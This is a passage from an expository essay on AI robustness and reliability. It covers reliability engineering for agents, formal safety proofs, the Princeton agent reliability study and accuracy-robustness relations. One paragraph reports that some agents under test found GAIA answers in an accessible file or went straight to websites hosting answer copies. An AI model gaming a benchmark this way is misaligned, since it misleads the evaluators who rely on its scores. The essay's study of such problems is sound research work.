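Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which the researchers sent to the US government in March, estimates that agents will probably need 99.9% to 99.999% reliability for the most dangerous uses, such as working alone in critical infrastructure. To be 95% confident that an agent reaches 99.999%, a tester would need about 300,000 independent trials without a failure. The team's own reliability score can't show whether an agent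 meets this standard because it isn't a success rate.

### Applying reliability engineering

Pan and colleagues (September 2026) begin with the narrow definition and the methods engineers already use for machines. They think a company can start without new statistics if it defines failure and keeps proper records. A shop with an AI agent that issues refunds could follow their programme like this.

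The shop first states a definition of failure, an operating envelope and evidence, which Pan and colleagues call the reliability triangle. Refunding the wrong order is a failure, and so is reading another customer's account, even if the refund is correct. The envelope lists the customers, requests, tools and attacks that the shop expects. The evidence comes from tests before release and records afterwards.

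Pan and colleagues also count a right answer as a failure if the model's written reasoning is unsound, and they count handing a case to a person as a success when the reasoning is incomplete. The first rule is hard to apply because, as they acknowledge, a model may write its explanation after the fact, so the text may not show how it reached the answer.

Next, the shop carries out a failure mode and effects analysis. Its engineers list the ways the agent could fail and, for each, the likely causes, the warning signs and the controls that would prevent it or limit the damage. Pan and colleagues look for failures at four levels:

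| Level | A possible failure of the refund agent | A possible control |
|---|---|---|
| Technical component | It misreads an order number | Check the number against the order records |
| Operational loop | It repeats a payment after the tool times out | Limit retries and confirm the payment's status |
| Agent's conduct | It issues a refund larger than it has authority to give | Put a separate gate between the agent and the payment system |
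| Network and governance | A second agent approves the refund on the strength of the first agent's summary | Make the second agent read the original request |

The shop then measures the agent on six dimensions. Four come from Rabanser and colleagues, and Pan and colleagues add two more, recoverability and governability. Recoverability is how well people or other systems can detect, stop, reverse or contain a failure. Engineers can measure it by the average time they take to find and repair a fault, and by how often they succeed in undoing the damage. Governability is whether people can audit and restrict the agent over time, for instance by tracing what it has stored about a customer and deleting it. Both depend heavily on the software and staff around the model, so a shop could improve them without changing the model.

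The next step is accelerated testing. Engineers can run a lamp hot for a few weeks to learn about years of wear, then use known relations between temperature and lifetime to work out its normal failure rate. The shop can similarly run more refund cases per day, feed the agent misleading or corrupted requests, or make its tools fail. Pan and colleagues use these tests to learn how performance degrades and whether the safeguards work. They give no such relation for misleading requests, so the tests don't tell the shop how often the agent will fail in ordinary use.

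That figure has to come from field monitoring. After release, a gate that the agent can't disable checks each action before it takes effect. Depending on the danger, the system may record extra details, pause, ask a person, block the action or isolate the agent. The shop logs every failure along with the agent's version and the number of tasks it has handled. Retraining the model or narrowing its permissions counts as a repair, and the shop compares failure rates before and after. Pan and colleagues would treat a self-improving system's changes to itself the same way, with independent tests after each one.

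They demonstrate the statistics on self-driving cars from four companies, which California required to report their disengagements, the occasions when a car left self-driving mode. The records cover December 2017 to November 2019 and contain 479 disengagements. If company m drove x miles in month t, Pan and colleagues model its number of disengagements as a Poisson variable (the usual model for counts of independent events) with the average

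x · exp(α + βt)

where α and β are fitted separately for each company. Exp(α) sets the starting rate per mile, and exp(β) is the factor by which the rate changes each month. The last column of the table gives approximate 95% ranges, worked out from the standard errors they report.

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Monthly change in rate | Likely range of monthly change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
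| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2.1% | −5% to +1% |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7.0% | −9% to −5% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −13.6% | −20% to −6% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.8% | −4% to +5% |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate, because its cars drove about 2.7 million miles, compared with roughly 98,000 for Zoox. Cruise and Pony AI clearly improved. Waymo seemed to improve slightly under the plain Poisson model, but its monthly counts varied about twice as much as that model allows. When Pan and colleagues widened the margin of error to account for this, they could no longer distinguish Waymo's trend from no change. They advise a company in that position to keep monitoring and not to report progress.

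These figures don't measure safety directly, since a disengagement isn't a crash and a car can behave dangerously without anyone taking over. Changes in routes or the fleet could also explain part of the trends. But the analysis was possible only because the companies reported both failures and miles. Pan and colleagues found no comparable long-term public records for AI agents. Existing incident collections don't record how many tasks the agents handled, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from them. Pan and colleagues consider this shortage of records a greater obstacle than any lack of categories.

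### Seeking formal guarantees

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose using proofs where other programmes rely on tests and records. Their approach has three components: a world model that describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces an auditable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

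Suppose a warehouse robot must never be moving within half a metre of a person. It travels at 2 metres per second and needs one second and one metre to stop. In the world model, people walk at up to 1.5 metres per second. If the robot starts braking as soon as anyone comes within three metres, the gap can shrink by at most 2.5 metres before it stops. That leaves at least half a metre, so the specification holds. This proof covers every path a walking person could take, which no number of test runs could do.

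But the proof fails if someone runs. Russell and colleagues generalised this objection in 2015. A proof shows that if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, the system's behaviour will satisfy requirements ψ, but φ may be false, or ψ may leave out something people care about. Krentsel and colleagues call these problems the model gap and the requirement gap. If the proof limits the chance of harm to ε while φ holds, and φ fails with probability δ, the total chance of harm can be as high as about ε + δ, so engineers would gain little by making ε tiny while δ remained large or unknown.

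Supporters can reply that a world model doesn't have to predict everything, as long as it covers the possibilities that matter. The warehouse's engineers could assume that people move at up to 10 metres per second, about as fast as a sprinter. The robot would then have to brake whenever anyone came within 11.5 metres, and in a busy warehouse it would hardly move. A more cautious model makes the guarantee hold more widely but makes the system less useful. Another way to handle uncertainty is to estimate the risk of harm under many possible models of the world. *Expert Survey* (2025), a survey of research priorities in AI reliability and security, includes this approach among its options as "guaranteed safe AI with Bayesian oracles".

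Engineers can also prove more limited properties. Russell and colleagues suggest proving that a system acts correctly given what it knows, which avoids having to model the real environment. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* suggests letting a system pursue its goal only while a known, cautious policy could still return it to safety. Rabanser and colleagues propose wrapping an unverified agent in a small verified program that blocks certain actions, such as deleting files outside its working folder. The wrapper would work even if nobody understood the agent, but it couldn't check whether the agent had edited the right file.

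Formal methods have succeeded in bounded settings. Researchers have verified seL4, the core of an operating system, and the US aircraft collision avoidance system. Neither project involved proving how a large neural network would behave in an open environment, so these successes are much stronger evidence that proofs are feasible for well-defined components than for general-purpose agents.

### Where the programmes differ

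| Programme | Main source of failure | What counts as success | Main methods | Place of robustness and reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and colleagues | Faulty design, wrong requirements, attacks or loss of control | The system does what people want | Proof, security and human control | Robustness is the umbrella |
| *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | New data unlike the training data | Good performance, and awareness of bad performance | Reweighting, varied training data, error estimates | Robustness includes predictability |
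| Dietterich | Gaps and errors in the system's model | Safety and success despite many kinds of fault | Cautious optimisation, anomaly detection | Robustness is close to dependability |
| DeepMind, 2018 | Unfamiliar conditions or badly stated goals | Depends on the category | A way of sorting problems | Robustness stands beside specification and assurance |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Rare events and attackers | Withstanding extremes | Stress tests, simulated events, monitoring | Robustness is separate from monitoring |
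| Tran and colleagues | Narrow tests and specialised methods | One model that does well on every type of task | Large-scale training, cheap ensembles | Robustness is one of three parts of reliability |
| Rabanser and colleagues | Developers who optimise for accuracy alone | Depends on how independently the agent works | Repeated and varied tests, monitoring | Robustness is one of four parts of reliability |
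| Pan and colleagues | Faults in components, operation, conduct or governance | Few failures in a stated envelope, with evidence | Failure analysis, accelerated tests, field records | Robustness is one of six dimensions used to assess reliability |
| Dalrymple and colleagues | Situations that tests miss | A proof relative to a world model | World model, specification and verifier | Both rest on the proof and its assumptions |

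The programmes would differ in how they judge an agent that declines an unfamiliar task. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and Pan and colleagues would count this as good behaviour if the agent had reason to expect failure. The agent would earn credit on Plex's tests of uncertainty but not on its tests of accuracy. It would pass verification against a specification that only forbids harm, but so would an agent that declined every task. A buyer who relies on such a proof still has to measure how much useful work the agent does.

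## Do robustness and reliability improve as models become more accurate?

If greater accuracy alone made models robust and reliable, developers could keep raising benchmark scores and ignore most of these programmes. The Plex results partly support this idea, because the image models that fitted their training data best were usually also the most robust. But Plex only classified inputs, whereas an agent works through many steps. The Princeton team has directly tested whether agents' reliability, in the broad sense, keeps up with their accuracy.

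### How the Princeton study worked

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. They gave each model 165 tasks from GAIA, a set of questions that call for web searches, files and several steps of reasoning, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. (Other researchers had found mistakes in the remaining 24.)

Each model attempted every task five times under the same conditions, with its temperature at zero if the provider allowed that. The researchers then changed one thing at a time:

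- GPT-4o rewrote each instruction in five ways, imitating hurried users who make typos and write "pls".
- A program made tools fail, with a fault on 20% of calls.
- Another program changed the format of the tools and their answers, so that 14:00 became 2:00 PM and "flight_number" became "flightNumber".

After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o checked records of the agents' actions for rule violations, such as refunding the wrong amount.

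The team calculates twelve scores from these runs, all between 0 and 1, with 1 the best. Four of them measure consistency. For outcome consistency, let p̂ₜ be the share of runs in which the agent succeeded at task t, out of T tasks:

C_out = (1/T) Σ (2p̂ₜ − 1)²

A task scores 1 if all the runs succeed or all fail. With five runs, it scores 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if they split three to two. Two more scores compare the agent's steps across runs. One compares how often the agent took each kind of step, and the other compares the order. An agent that searches, reads and calculates in one run, then searches, calculates and reads in the next, gets 1 for the mix of steps but 0.33 for the order. The remaining consistency score falls as cost, time and the number of calls vary more from run to run.

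Robustness has three scores, for rewording, tool faults and changed formats. Each compares accuracy under the change with ordinary accuracy:

R = min(Acc_changed / Acc_ordinary, 1)

An agent that drops from 80% to 72% after the change scores 0.9. The score is capped at 1, so an agent gets no credit for doing better after the change. The measures of predictability are calibration, discrimination and the Brier score. Safety has one score for how often an agent broke a rule and another for how serious the violations were.

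The overall score is the simple average of consistency, predictability and robustness, excluding safety. Consistency gives equal weight to outcomes, steps and resources. Only the Brier score counts towards predictability, and robustness is the average of its three scores.

### Old and new models compared

The team's dashboard, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, covers all 15 models, including four released after the preprint's cut-off in January 2026. The GAIA scores below come from the leaderboard's *Benchmark* page, and the τ-bench scores come from its pages on individual models: *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

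| Test and model | Accuracy, % | Overall score | Outcome consistency | Calibration | Discrimination | Tool faults | Rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA: Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | 12.9 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.38 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| GAIA: Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | 52.5 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| GAIA: Gemini 2.5 Flash (April 2025) | 46.7 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.97 | 0.69 |
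| GAIA: GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 33.2 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| GAIA: GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 62.8 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| GAIA: Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026) | 79.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| τ-bench: Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| τ-bench: GPT-5.2 | 60.3 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| τ-bench: GPT-5.5 | 79.5 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

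More accurate models tend to have higher overall scores, with a correlation of about 0.76 across the 15 models on GAIA. But accuracy on GAIA ranges from 13% to 79%, while the overall score ranges only from 0.69 to 0.85. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of large gains in accuracy brought small gains in reliability, with moderate progress on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. The pattern is the same for models from all three companies.

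The comparison is slightly unfair to the newer models because the older ones already scored high on some components, leaving little room for improvement. Claude 3 Haiku failed about four in five τ-bench tasks, yet it scored 0.98 for robustness because its already low accuracy barely dropped. GPT-5.5's overall score on the same tasks is nearly 0.19 higher, and about five-sixths of that difference comes from predictability.

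The parts of the score differ widely in how they correlate with accuracy. On GAIA, the correlation is about 0.77 for calibration, 0.42 for robustness to rewording, 0.31 for outcome consistency and −0.32 for discrimination. With only 15 models, many of them closely related, a correlation between about −0.5 and 0.5 could easily be due to chance.

### Calibration rose, partly by arithmetic

Rabanser and colleagues count calibration among the clearest improvements and suggest that developers may be training for it. But some of the gain would have come from higher accuracy alone. An agent that says it is 95% confident after every task would have a calibration score of 0.26 if it succeeded on 20.5% of tasks and 0.85 if it succeeded on 79.5%, although it would be no better at judging its own work. Those were the accuracies of Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5.5 on τ-bench, where their actual calibration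 scores were 0.33 and 0.89. Higher accuracy could therefore account for the whole gain between them. The researchers also describe all the agents on τ-bench as severely overconfident.

GAIA gives better evidence of real progress. GPT-5.2 answered only a third of the questions correctly but had a calibration score of 0.81, which is possible only if its average stated confidence was also low, at no more than about 52%.

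To decide which invoices to check, a clerk needs to know where the model is likely to be wrong, not just how often. Discrimination, which measures how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, has not improved in the same way. It rose on τ-bench, where Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.41, below the 0.5 that random guesses would give, and GPT-5.5's confidence was fairly informative. But most models on τ-bench could not raise their accuracy noticeably by dropping the tasks with the lowest confidence. On GAIA, the most accurate of the 15 models, Gemini 3.5 Flash, had the worst discrimination. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench makes self-assessment easier because the agent can see how the simulated customer reacts, whereas a wrong answer from a web search may look just like a right one.

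### Consistency is harder to read

GPT-5.5 scored 0.60 for outcome consistency on GAIA, which means that it succeeded in some runs and failed in others on between 42% and 63% of the tasks, depending on how the runs split. Claude 3 Haiku, which is two years older, scored 0.84. This fits the team's wider finding that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones. For instance, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro both scored 0.73.

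But an agent that fails nearly everything is consistent for a bad reason. If its accuracy is a, its outcome consistency cannot be lower than (2a − 1)², which is 0.55 for Claude 3 Haiku on GAIA and only 0.07 for GPT-5.5. A fairer measure divides the disagreement between runs by the most disagreement possible at that accuracy:

D = (1 − C_out) / (4a(1 − a))

This is the share of the variation in an agent's results that comes from rerunning the same task rather than from differences between tasks. It is 47% for GPT-5.2, 43% for GPT-5.5, 36% for Claude 3 Haiku, 27% for both Gemini 2.5 models and 24% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. With this measure, the correlation between accuracy and consistency across the 15 models rises from 0.31 to about 0.52, so the published formula understates the connection between the two. Even so, the larger Gemini 2.5 model was no more consistent than the smaller one, and GPT-5.5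 varied more than models with lower accuracy.

The differences on τ-bench are too small to support much of a conclusion. The paper describes five runs per task, but the dashboard's figures are consistent with three. GPT-5.5's success rate of 79.5% matches 62 successes in 78 runs, which is three runs on each of 26 tasks. With five runs per task, or 130 in total, no whole number of successes rounds to 79.5%. If each task was run three times, GPT-5.5's score implies mixed results on five of the 26 tasks, compared with seven for Claude 3 Haiku.

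Agents were more consistent in which steps they took than in the order they took them. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 scored 0.71 for consistency in its mix of steps, 0.53 for their order, and 0.61 for its use of money, time and other resources. For most models, resource use became less predictable on harder questions, which matters to a company with a budget even if every answer is right.

### Tool faults, rewording and broken rules

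Tool faults did little harm. On GAIA, 14 of the 15 models kept at least 95% of their accuracy, and the exception was GPT-5.2, which kept 62%. The test was milder than it sounds, though. In the code that Rabanser and colleagues print, the program that injects a fault retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery, before the agent sees an error. The share of calls on which a fault gets through is

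0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 2.1%

so an agent that makes ten calls has about an 81% chance of meeting no fault at all. The researchers say that their changes cover only some of what happens in real use, where a supplier may reorganise a whole database, and they ask for harder tests.

Rewording the tasks separated the models much more. On GAIA, scores ranged from 0.66 to 1.00, and the only model that scored 1.00 had an accuracy of 34%. On τ-bench, most of the leading models did well. Rabanser and colleagues attribute the difference to how much freedom each test allows. When a customer asks to change a flight, the agent has few possible actions even if the wording is unusual. But a slightly different reading of a research question can lead the agent to different web pages, and the misunderstanding grows from there.

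Not every rewording was equivalent to the original. One question asked for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A rewording in the paper names France and Paris, so the agent doesn't have to work out the country or its capital. If many rewordings helped in this way, they would hide some loss of robustness.

Newer models were safer in that they broke rules less often. On τ-bench, Claude 3 Haiku broke at least one rule in 64% of its runs, compared with 5% for GPT-5.2 and 6% for GPT-5.5. The most common violations were wrong charges and refunds. When the newer models did break a rule, the violation was nearly as serious on average. On a scale where a low-severity violation counts as 0.25 and a high-severity one as 1, the average was 0.70 for Claude 3 Haiku and 0.60 for GPT-5.5, though the GPT-5.5 figure is very rough because it comes from about five runs.

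### How much depends on the set-up

The study uses one scaffold for each of its two benchmarks. A scaffold is the software that gives a model tools and instructions and keeps it working until it finishes, and it can affect results as much as the model. On CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce the results of published research, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77.8% in the Claude Code scaffold, according to the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Claude Opus 4.5*. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* reports 42.2% and 33.3% for the same model in two other scaffolds. The 33.3% score came from the leaderboard's general-purpose scaffold, which the Princeton team used for GAIA. Nobody knows yet how a better scaffold would change the reliability scores, but the team plans to find out.

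Agents could also find the answers to GAIA tasks. When the researchers checked their set-up, they found that the correct answer was in a file the agent could open, that file paths revealed the benchmark's name, and that some agents had gone directly to websites that host copies of the answers. They fixed these problems before the final version. They also found that every task with a spreadsheet had failed because the set-up was missing a piece of software.

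Four readers independently pointed out that the consistency formula in the preprint was wrong. It divided one estimate of the variance by another that was always smaller unless all the runs agreed. With five runs, any disagreement gave a result of 1 − 5/4, or −0.25, and the software set negative scores to zero. A task on which four of the five runs agreed therefore got the same score as one on which they split almost evenly. The correction made the scale smooth, but the score still overstates an erratic agent's consistency when there are few runs. An agent that succeeds half the time at random would average 0.2 over five runs and would approach zero only with many more.

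Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their weights are subjective, that a temperature of zero may make agents look steadier than they are in normal use, and that a model is an imperfect judge of safety. The judge they used, GPT-4o, is older than most of the models it judged. These limitations don't undermine the contrast between calibration and discrimination, which doesn't depend on the weights or the judge. The gap between the growth in accuracy and the growth in the overall score is less certain, because different weights would change its size.

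### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data

Researchers have studied the link between accuracy and robustness for longer in image recognition, where the answer looked simpler at first. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues measured the accuracy of many classifiers on test data like their training data and on shifted data, such as wildlife photographs from cameras in new places. They plotted the two accuracies against each other on axes stretched near 0% and 100%, so that a rise from 98% to 99% covers more distance than a rise from 50% to 51%. On most of the datasets, the points fell close to a straight line. Changing the type of network, the amount of training data or the length of training moved a model along the line but seldom off it.

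Nearly all the models lost accuracy on the shifted data, but the classifier that did best on familiar photographs was usually also the best on unfamiliar ones.

Taori and colleagues had introduced a measure for the exceptions a year earlier. Let β(x) be the accuracy on shifted data that the line predicts for a model with an accuracy of x on ordinary data. The effective robustness of a model f is

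ρ(f) = Acc_shifted(f) − β(Acc_ordinary(f))

Suppose that ordinary models with 60% accuracy on familiar data get 45% on shifted data, and that those with 90% get 81%. The Princeton ratio rises from 0.75 to 0.90, so the more accurate models look more robust. Their effective robustness is still zero, because they do exactly as well on shifted data as expected from their accuracy on familiar data. A buyer needs the ratio to know how much performance will fall. Effective robustness is the measure for a researcher testing whether a new training method improves robustness beyond what higher accuracy would bring.

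Most methods that researchers designed to improve robustness gave little or no improvement on natural shifts in the data. The main exception was CLIP, which OpenAI trained in 2021 on 400 million captioned images from the web. CLIP and an older network, ResNet-101, both scored 76.2% on ImageNet, the standard set of labelled photographs. On sketches of the same kinds of objects, ResNet-101 scored 25.2% and CLIP scored 60.2%. When OpenAI's researchers then adapted CLIP to ImageNet, its accuracy there rose by about nine percentage points, but its average accuracy on shifted data fell slightly. Later experiments traced most of CLIP's advantage to the variety of its training images, which suggests that robustness depends on how a model becomes accurate as well as on how accurate it is.

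The line can also break down or slope the other way. Miller and colleagues found only a weak relation on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images in which the shifted data come from a different hospital. In 2023 Teney and colleagues reported real datasets, including Camelyon17, on which some models that did better on familiar data did worse on shifted data. A network can gain accuracy at one hospital by learning the colour of its stains, then make errors at another hospital where the stains differ. Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed such cases because the models they compared were too similar. The line is common among models trained in similar ways, but a tester should check that it holds for the relevant shift before relying on it.

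### When larger language models guessed more

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, published in *Nature* in 2024, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested older and newer models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and rearranging information. They compared the results with how hard people found each question.

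The larger and more heavily trained models got more answers right. They also gave more wrong answers, because the early models often avoided the question and the later ones rarely did. People checking the answers often missed errors on hard questions. Models did better on questions that people found easy, but users could not trust them completely at any level of difficulty. Robustness to wording mostly improved with size and training, though some weak spots remained. "Less reliable" in the title therefore refers to how errors are distributed and whether people can spot them, not to every property that reliability covers in the broad sense.

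These models are several generations old, and part of the finding no longer holds. On Artificial Analysis's test of obscure facts, the leading models now give more right answers than GPT-5 did and far fewer wrong ones. But current models of similar ability differ greatly in how much they guess, which suggests that developers' choices, and not accuracy alone, determine this. The finding that models have no completely safe zone has held up better, since the best models still fail a few of the easy questions in *Humanity's First Exam*.

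### Are the remaining errors random?

An error that an agent makes on every run needs a different fix from one that it makes only on some runs. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, from early 2026, Hägele and colleagues divide a model's error into bias, which is the same in every run, and variance, which differs between runs. They call the share that comes from variance "incoherence". In their tests, models' errors became more incoherent the longer the models spent reasoning or acting. Larger models tended to be more coherent on easy tasks, but on hard ones they were often no more coherent and sometimes less so.

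For a task that an agent passes with probability p, the average squared error splits as

1 − p = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p)

where the first part is bias and the second is variance. Incoherence is then p(1 − p)/(1 − p), which is simply p. By this version of the measure, an agent that succeeds nine times in ten has an incoherence of 0.9, and one that succeeds once in ten has 0.1. Better agents will look more incoherent on such a task even if nothing else about them has changed, so a comparison between large and small models needs care. The finding about length is harder to explain away, because success rates usually fall on longer tasks and this arithmetic would then predict less incoherence.

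Evidence from shorter tasks points the other way. Nearly all of GPT-6.2 Astra's few failures on *Humanity's First Exam* recurred on every try. Toloka, which sells data and testing to AI developers, reports in *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* that on routine office tasks, retries tend to produce the same wrong answer, rival companies' models fail the same tasks in the same way, and new versions don't help. Toloka has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the conclusion fits what Kelly and colleagues found about models sharing mistakes.

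Both patterns can hold at once. On a short question, a leading model either can or can't read the picture, and chance has little effect on the result. Over hundreds of steps, small differences can grow. The Princeton results on GAIA's three difficulty levels fall between these patterns, since some models became more consistent on the harder questions and others became less so. Some of the gains in consistency probably came from models failing the same question every time.

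### What accuracy brings by itself

Rabanser and colleagues discuss the objection that good enough models will be reliable anyway. They agree that a model with 100% accuracy would be perfectly consistent, and calibrated if it always reported 100% confidence, but reply that current models are far from that accuracy on realistic tasks. The bound on outcome consistency guarantees a score of only 0.36 at 80% accuracy, but 0.91 at 97.8%, which GPT-6.2 Astra reached on *Humanity's First Exam*. The objection has therefore become fairly strong for easy, short tasks, but it is weak for work that agents still fail one time in five.

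Below that ceiling, accuracy under changed conditions usually rises with ordinary accuracy, if the models had similar training and the change doesn't make a useful clue misleading. Calibration scores also rise, partly as an arithmetic result of higher accuracy, and newer models break fewer rules. Consistency rises less dependably, and larger models aren't necessarily more consistent. Robustness to rewording depends on the model and on how much freedom the task allows. A model's ability to identify its own failures has the weakest link with accuracy, and on GAIA the most accurate model was the worst at it. A company that replaces its agent with a more accurate one can expect fewer mistakes, but it should test again whether a clerk can use the agent's confidence to choose which invoices to check.

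## Are robustness and reliability one goal or two?

A company that replaces its AI agent may find that the new one fails less often overall but copes worse when conditions change. There are three main views on whether this is a trade-off between two goals or a shortfall in one. Some engineers treat robustness as part of reliability, because a failure under changed conditions is still a failure. Others treat the two as separate goals, because a system can have either without the other. A third group expects sufficiently capable models to have both, so they see no need to measure either one separately.

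### Overlapping words

Some of the disagreement is about vocabulary. *Fault tolerance and resilience* (Strigini, 2012) explains that "reliability" acquired a technical meaning much narrower than its everyday one, and that some computer engineers then adopted "dependability" for the everyday meaning. AI researchers who use "reliability" in the broad sense have in effect returned to everyday usage, which includes robustness, since nobody would call a car reliable if it broke down whenever it rained.

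Grote, Genin and Sullivan also use "reliability" broadly in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, a survey for philosophers. They ask whether people can justifiably rely on a model because it did well in training, and they treat robustness as one part of the answer. They take their definition of robustness from Freiesleben and Grote, who describe it as a relation between a target, such as a model, and a modifier, such as the data it meets in use. The target is robust if its performance stays fairly stable when the modifier changes within a range that people can reasonably expect. How large a drop in performance is acceptable depends on how serious the errors would be. Freiesleben and Grote also call robustness "an independent epistemic concept", but it can still be part of reliability while needing its own test.

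Engineers have complained for decades about the number of competing terms. In 2004 Avižienis and colleagues objected to the "unnecessarily confusing introduction" of supposedly new concepts for the same things. They compared dependability, high confidence, survivability and trustworthiness, and judged all four essentially equivalent in their goals. The list had grown by 2017, when Avižienis's *A visit to the jungle of terminology* compared dependability with nine widely used terms, including reliability, robustness, resilience and self-healing.

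In a set of slides, Laprie, who co-wrote the 2004 paper, classes reliability, safety and availability as properties of the service. Robustness, survivability and resilience describe whether dependability persists through a certain kind of event, such as a fault from outside or a change in technology. On this view, robustness and reliability belong to different categories. Similarly, fuel economy and braking distance are properties of a car, and winter is a condition under which either can be measured.

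### Two systems that change places

Suppose a company is choosing between two assistants for filing invoices. Most invoices arrive as clean scans, but some arrive as creased or badly lit photographs, which are the disturbed conditions here. Assistant X fails on 1% of the scans and 40% of the photographs, while Assistant Y fails on 4% of each.

Let a be an assistant's failure rate in normal conditions, s the amount by which its failure rate rises in disturbed ones, and d the share of use that is disturbed. Its overall failure rate is

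q = (1 − d)a + d(a + s) = a + sd

which is 1% + 39% × d for X and always 4% for Y.

| Share of use that is disturbed | X fails | Y fails | More reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00% | 4.00% | X |
| 5% | 2.95% | 4.00% | X |
| 7.7% | 4.00% | 4.00% | Equal |
| 20% | 8.80% | 4.00% | Y |
| 100% | 40.00% | 4.00% | Y |

The two assistants are equally reliable where a + sd is the same for both:

d* = (a_Y − a_X) / (s_X − s_Y) = (4 − 1) / (39 − 0) = 1/13, or about 7.7%

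Y is more robust than X in every row because s doesn't depend on d. But we need to know d, which is the operational profile in its simplest form, to tell which system is more reliable in the narrow sense. Robustness is the slope of the line, so it describes how much reliability changes when the profile does. A system that is better in both kinds of conditions is more reliable under every profile, with no crossover.

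With many kinds of conditions, the overall rate is the sum Σ pᵢqᵢ that engineers use for any operational profile. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) builds a method on this sum. The method divides the possible inputs into small cells and estimates how often the classifier is right within each cell, which measures its robustness to small changes. It then estimates reliability by weighting these results by how often each cell occurs in use.

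Zhao and colleagues demonstrated the method on points in a two-dimensional square, which they divided into 62,500 cells, 250 along each side. The method is hard to apply to data with many more dimensions. A black-and-white picture of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 dimensions, so the same division would need 250⁷⁸⁴ cells. Many cells also contain no data. They fill those in with the classifier's own majority answer, which assumes some of the competence the method is meant to assess.

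For rare shocks, engineers often use a simpler formula that Strigini describes. If disturbances occur with frequency f and the system tolerates a share c of them, it fails with frequency (1 − c)f. If X receives 50 bad photographs a month and tolerates 60% of them, it fails on 20. The company can reduce failures by making X more tolerant or getting customers to send better pictures. The formula is attractive because engineers can measure c in a laboratory, where they can create as many disturbances as they like, and then use that value wherever they know f. But c depends on the mix of disturbances. If X handles creases but not poor light, its measured tolerance won't hold for customers who work at night.

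### What robustness adds when the profile is uncertain

If the company knows only that d will average 5%, X's expected failure rate is still 2.95%, because the formula is linear in d. A company that cares only about the average should therefore choose X, but one that has promised its customers a failure rate below 5% every month has a reason to prefer Y. Y's expected rate stays at 4%, while X's passes 5% in any month when more than about 10.3% of invoices are disturbed.

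Timing matters too, because reliability in the narrow sense is the chance of getting through a whole period without failure. Suppose the assistant files 20 invoices a day and d is 20%. If the bad photographs arrive at random, X has a 16% chance of a day without failures, compared with 44% for Y. If they all arrive on one day in five, X's chance is 82% on each of the other four days and almost zero on the bad one, for an average of 65%. X then has more failure-free days than Y, even though it fails on more than twice as many invoices.

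If the company can recognise bad photographs on arrival, it can send those to Y and everything else to X, which lowers the failure rate at d = 20% to 1.6%.

### Can a system have one without the other?

Zhao and colleagues give the example of a classifier that answers "dogs" to every picture. It is useless, but it is perfectly robust in the sense many researchers use, in which small changes to the input must not change the output. It isn't robust if robustness means stable performance, because its accuracy would fall from 90% to 10% if the share of dog pictures did. An assistant that fails on 40% of invoices in all conditions is a better example of robustness without reliability, because its performance is stable but too poor to rely on.

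Current language models sometimes make a milder version of the dog classifier's mistake, giving a familiar answer when the question has changed. In about 8% of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues examined, the model had solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise. For example, it gave the textbook answer to a riddle with one altered condition. A model should ignore changes in wording that don't affect the answer and respond to those that do.

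Whether a system can be reliable without being robust is more controversial. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, discusses a model that detects Covid-19 from chest X-rays. Its training images of healthy and infected patients came from different collections, which showed different amounts of space above the patients' shoulders, and the model learned to use that space as a clue. Vandenburgh supposes that such a model is nevertheless highly accurate in practice. A doctor who believes its diagnosis will usually be right, but partly by luck, like someone who reads the correct time from a stopped clock.

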